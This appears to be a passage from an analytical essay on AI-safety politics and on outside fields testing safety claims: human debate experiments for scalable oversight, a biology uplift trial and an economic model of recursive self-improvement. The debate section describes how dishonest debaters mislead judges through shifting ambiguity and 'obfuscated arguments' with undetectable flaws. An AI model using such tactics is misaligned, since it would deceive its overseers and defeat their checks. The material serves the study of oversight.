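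Cowen was wrong within the year if talks and a hotline count as cooperation, but he has been right so far if he meant an agreement that limits what either country may build and lets someone check compliance. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or who would monitor it. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened controls on Chinese access to American chips.

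Cowen's reasoning was weaker than his conclusion. Rivals' failure to settle a war or a trade dispute is weak evidence about whether they will exchange warnings, because warnings require little from either side and help both. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after they nearly fought a nuclear war.

The new talks could easily fail. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and quotes an economist who thinks this makes it harder for Trump to deliver what he promises. The Baruch Plan also got caught up in a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. A useful test of the talks would be whether either government tells the other about an embarrassing incident before the press reports it.

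People worried about AI have also misjudged politics. In the AI 2027 scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and gradually merges its best researchers into one group. In July 2026, Xi was urging other countries to use open-source AI. China may have a secret programme, and a scenario is not a firm prediction, but readers of AI 2027 would have expected something closer to the nuclear arms race of the late 1940s. Opponents of SB 1047 said it would drive companies out of California and supporters said it would make AI safer, but the bill was vetoed, so neither prediction can be tested.

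### The quiet strategy

Staying out of ordinary politics was perhaps the most consequential political judgement AI-safety advocates made. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes years in which they preferred long blog posts and private meetings with officials to public campaigns. They feared that if politicians and the public understood how powerful AI might become, governments and companies would race to build it.

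This strategy was defensible. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But that also counts against the strategy, since the race began anyway and the advocates had few allies when it did. By 2026 a political fund backed by AI investors and executives had reported raising more than $75 million. Outsiders also found the secrecy suspicious. Insularity was among the most common complaints in a survey of 17 prominent AI-safety experts. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

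The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement. He thinks AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could lose both. He also expects a movement that takes up everyone's worries to stop campaigning about extinction, because people turn out for a ban on data centres or a law to protect children. A 2025 poll supports his view, since extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. A march against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 also supports it, since it attracted a couple of hundred people at most.

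Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the group Humans First, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He says Congress will legislate about AI regardless, and the people who take part will decide what the law covers. If extinction is last on the list, the people worried about it need allies. Some of the best-known advocates of caution now seem to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march.

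California and New York have both passed laws on catastrophic risk without large demonstrations, so Transformer's claim that working through well-connected experts has failed is too strong. But passing those laws took more than experts. The sponsors of California's SB 53 included a youth organisation and an economic security group, and Wiener, who introduced the bill, had spent years in the legislature. The record so far suggests that organised allies and a skilled legislator are more effective than either private persuasion or mass protest, at least for modest laws in friendly states.

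The atomic scientists campaigned publicly eighty years earlier. In the last months of 1945, about thirty of them went to Washington, where they gave interviews, lobbied Congress and became famous. They got much of what they wanted at home, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. But the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that they gave far more thought that year to the domestic law than to the American plans for international control. When Truman handed those plans to Baruch, the scientists were unhappy but unprepared to respond effectively.

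## Cases in which another field tested an AI-safety claim

Researchers have sometimes tested AI-safety claims with another field's methods. These cases are the most direct evidence of whether AI-safety researchers need other fields, because they show whether outside methods changed what those researchers could defend. Psychology experiments raised concern by exposing a flaw in a method that AI-safety researchers had hoped to use. A laboratory biology trial and an economic calculation lowered concern, at least about the AI systems of the time. These examples can't show how often an outside test would change anyone's mind, because they were selected and tests with striking results are more likely to become well known.

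### Testing AI debate with people

Debate is one proposed method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win. Debate relies on the hypothesis, stated in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), that the most convincing argument leads to a true and useful answer.

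Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one AI system suggests Alaska while another suggests Bali. The first system objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user can follow each step even if they knew none of this beforehand. If the first system debates well and has no further objection, that is evidence for Bali, because it would have raised a better objection if there were one.

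Irving and Askell, both at OpenAI, pointed out that debate depends on the judges as much as on the AI systems. Debate will give better answers if judges drop a bias when someone points it out, but worse ones if they like hearing it confirmed, because the systems will learn to exploit it. They suspected that debate works only with judges above some level of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

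In 2019, AI systems were far too weak to debate in ordinary language, so machine-learning research couldn't settle this. Irving and Askell instead proposed experiments without AI. One person would argue for the true answer, another would argue for a false one, and a third, who didn't know the answer, would judge. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company would hire social scientists to work on this full time.

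Irving and Askell had already tried such a debate informally. In one game, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw no part of the photograph until the end, when each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to a smaller and smaller part of the picture. But Irving and Askell didn't trust the result, because a judge could catch the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. People find it hard to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not.

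In another trial, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge, who believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. An experienced teacher might have predicted this problem, which had nothing to do with machine learning. The next debate went better because the judge could ask questions throughout.

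Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes more thorough experiments, in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The liars had several effective tricks, such as saying something ambiguous early on and later claiming whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano added a form of cross-examination to stop this. With AI systems, the overseers could save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent could later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since, so a liar would find it hard to keep its story consistent.

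### A mistake that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano also found a trick they couldn't stop, which they call an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument for a true conclusion, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

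Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose a liar claims that the number can't be divided into smaller factors. The liar picks a number X and splits the claim in two, saying that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater may have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge might see that one side's problem is much harder than the other's. But they found less obvious versions of the problem for all of the physics questions they were studying.

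A liar can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake is, by choosing supporting claims that are probably true if the liar's answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the liar makes ten independent claims of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,024. The argument therefore almost certainly rests on at least one false claim, which the opponent has no easy way to identify.

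Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950, so the debate would save almost no work.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything an AI knows, as long as it could be supported by an argument, of any length, whose individual steps people can understand. After the experiments, they thought people could trust only arguments short enough to check, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn them. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

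Other researchers, including Irving, had raised the general problem theoretically years earlier. The experiments showed that people arguing in ordinary language could create it often and on purpose. However, Barnes and Christiano are AI-safety researchers who borrowed a method from psychology, so this case is better evidence for running experiments with people than for hiring psychologists. They also concluded that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better for the next step.

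According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, reasoning that is short for an AI can be impossibly long when written out in steps that a person can judge. Theorists have more recently proposed a way for the honest debater to win without finding the false step, but it works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its supporting claims. Many real arguments may not meet that condition.

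In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models debated questions about stories that the human judges hadn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. That is a large improvement, but the judges were still wrong about one time in eight, and the test was fairly easy. A debater can often settle a question about a story by quoting a sentence from it, which leaves little room for an obfuscated argument. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses a much more ambitious hope, that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, someone will have fully understood why it is correct.

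The title of Irving and Askell's paper has also led people to overestimate the demand for social scientists. A computational cognitive scientist who fitted the job description almost perfectly warned about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the post, there were at most about two such jobs a year, and they suited people with doctorates who could program, run large experiments and work with machine-learning engineers. An applicant for a similar job at DeepMind said the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

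The warning is fair about the jobs, but the broader reading has some basis in the paper, which lists economics, political science and law among the useful fields. Still, the experiments it describes need a narrow set of skills and mostly concern how individuals reason. The paper doesn't call for historians or show that AI-safety organisations had begun to study how governments behave.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

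Another claim is that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Many researchers and companies worry about this because models do better than experts on some tests of biological knowledge. The claim concerns people who misuse AI, so it falls outside Carlsmith's six premises about AI systems that seek power. One reason to doubt it is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination.

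Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the claim with a randomized controlled trial, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

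The participants got safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three tasks in the core sequence resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind commonly used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

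| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Forecast for the core sequence | 27% | 12% |

The forecasts in the last row came from a survey of subject-matter experts and superforecasters. If they had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the sequence, but only four did. Most forecasters of AI benchmarks, by contrast, have expected too little. Someone who corrected for that by raising every forecast about AI would have done even worse here.

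The trial provides much less evidence about whether AI made a difference. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have greatly reduced or greatly increased a novice's chances. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within that range. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

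Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI finished growing their cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They estimated from all the tasks combined that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

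The participants' experience helps explain the gap between test scores and laboratory work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice couldn't easily recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

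However, tacit knowledge explains only part of the result. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling DNA turned out to be much harder, even though it depends more on written information, which ought to suit a language model. A biologist relying on the theory of tacit knowledge would have been wrong about which tasks would stop people.

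The trial lowers concern about novices using one generation of models. It also shows that a model's high score on a biology test doesn't prove that a novice could do the work with its help. But it doesn't show that the danger is small. Newer models have replaced the ones in the trial, and someone with laboratory training might benefit more because they would notice bad advice. However, the trial left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as getting the materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

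One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, which could benefit from a reassuring result. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues registered their main analysis before they knew which participants had used AI, so it would have been hard to adjust the result to suit anyone.

### Can AI research speed itself up?

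Many arguments for AI risk assume that AI will improve itself faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early version in 1965. He wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. If he is right, governments may have very little time to learn from warning shots. A LessWrong reader offered $300 for someone to model this self-improvement.

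Economists have studied a similar question for decades, because new ideas help people find further ideas in every industry. The result depends on whether ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, an industry's percentage growth stays constant if doubling its technology also doubles the amount it improves each year. Growth accelerates if the yearly improvement more than doubles, and slows if it less than doubles. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this increase has been well below the level needed for acceleration, so companies have had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain the same pace.

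*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. It defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. AI differs from farming because its products can help with the research. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is found by multiplying the strengths of its links, so one weak link can stop the acceleration even if AI does all the research. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his premise alone.

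They estimate the links with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. As a rough guide, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation goes like this:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a tripling of effort seems to produce a tripling of efficiency.
2. Tripling efficiency has the same effect on capability as tripling the computing power used in training, which adds about 7.1 points to the index (6.5 × ln 3).
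3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7.1 points must be enough to triple research effort again. This requires each point to add about 15%, compounded continuously (ln 3 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.15).

The hardest number to find is how much each point adds to productivity. Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over roughly the same period, so each point added about 9% (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09). To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure is twofold, each point added only about 4%.

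The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they cite one estimate of tenfold growth. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the engineers' estimate of 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies have data that would settle much of this, and Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like the companies to publish.

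They also expect the loop to get stronger, because each recent model has added more to research than the ones before it. Their estimate is an average over a period that began when it was unclear whether coding assistants helped, so the latest few points may have added more than 9% each. The calculation also leaves out the revenue that more capable AI earns. Companies can spend it on chips and data, which could speed up progress even if the research loop alone is too weak to do so.

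Other parts of the model give reasons to expect an acceleration to run out. Suppose that training an AI requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's share to zero, training still needs half the original computing power. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. AI might also improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, but slowly at the messier tasks that matter to most of the economy. A forecast of AI taking over society also requires progress at the messier tasks, because a computer can't check whether a political strategy is right.

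Cunningham and colleagues add that politics could stop an acceleration that is technically possible. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects. The model has no equation for such opposition, so a political scientist could still contribute a great deal.

This is the kind of model Cowen asked for, but it covers only one step of the argument. It doesn't cover whether a rapidly improving AI would seek power or whether people could stop it. It lowers concern that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun by September 2026, but offers little reassurance about later years. Its main contribution is to turn a dispute about whether an explosion is plausible into a few measurable quantities.

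The economists weren't complete outsiders either. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and METR helped to fund the paper. These close links to AI safety didn't lead to an alarming answer, but they may explain how the economists got support for their work, when Growiec had struggled even to get a paper on AI risk reviewed.

### What the economists' statement does and doesn't say

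Cunningham also helped organise *We Must Act Now*, a public statement by economists, with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek. It appeared on 13 July 2026 with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later it had almost 2,000 (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz, Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson all signed it.

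The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It mentions the risk of widespread job losses and the chance of much higher living standards, and calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand and steer the change. It does not mention extinction or loss of control.

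The statement doesn't test any claim, and the number of signatures is weak evidence because most of the signatories hadn't investigated the question separately. The wording also commits them to very little. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reports that the statement is 88 words long and that both Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed it. These two prominent computer scientists have disagreed publicly for years about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, so a text that both can sign doesn't help settle that question.

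The statement shows that worry about very powerful AI has spread well beyond the rationalist community, and among people with little else in common politically. Cowen signed it, although he wrote in 2023 that society should take the plunge. He can consistently believe that AI may transform the economy and that stopping it would be a mistake. But calling for "guardrails" before the transformation means assuming that people can foresee roughly where to put them, and that assumption fits awkwardly with his radical agnosticism.

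The economist John Cochrane, of the Hoover Institution, rejected that assumption. He objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. On a Cato Institute podcast, he said economists normally ask someone who wants regulation to identify a market failure and show how the regulation would fix it. The statement does neither. He also pointed out that earlier inventions had not caused permanent mass unemployment, and expected people to deal with problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft safety.

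Cochrane is right that the statement gives no argument for any particular policy. His aircraft example is less persuasive as a general rule. Engineers learned a lot from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. Waiting works well for dangers like that, and for most job losses, but people disagree about whether AI's worst dangers are like that. Cochrane also said that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies. If so, that is a reason to discount both the signatories' warning and his own prediction that grandchildren will be dramatically better off.

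Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, defended steering AI on different grounds. He told critics that the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so companies should redirect AI towards helping workers. His argument is partly a judgement about what kind of economy is desirable. Cochrane and Acemoglu are both distinguished economists and they disagree, so saying that economists should be included in the debate settles little.

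### A report with many authors

The International AI Safety Report is a permanent effort to bring different fields together. Governments commissioned it at the British AI summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it. Its purpose is to summarise the evidence without recommending policies.

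People who study AI do most of the writing, but the advisers come from a wider range of fields. For the first full edition, in January 2025, they included Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology. Published arguments have therefore had at least some exposure to people outside AI safety who might object to them.

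Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion. The 2025 edition said that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. This is more informative than a forced consensus, and it includes minority views, which SAGE's minutes left out. The report also points out gaps in the evidence. Hong and colleagues cite the 2026 edition to support their point that too few studies had examined whether AI's test scores translate into real laboratory skill.

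But readers can't tell from a phrase such as "some experts" how many there are, what they know or how they reached their view. Nor can they tell whether the economists and sociologists who advised on the report see the risk differently from the computer scientists, or whether each group is more confident about the other's subject than its own. The report could show this by publishing each contributor's estimates for each step of the argument, along with their field.
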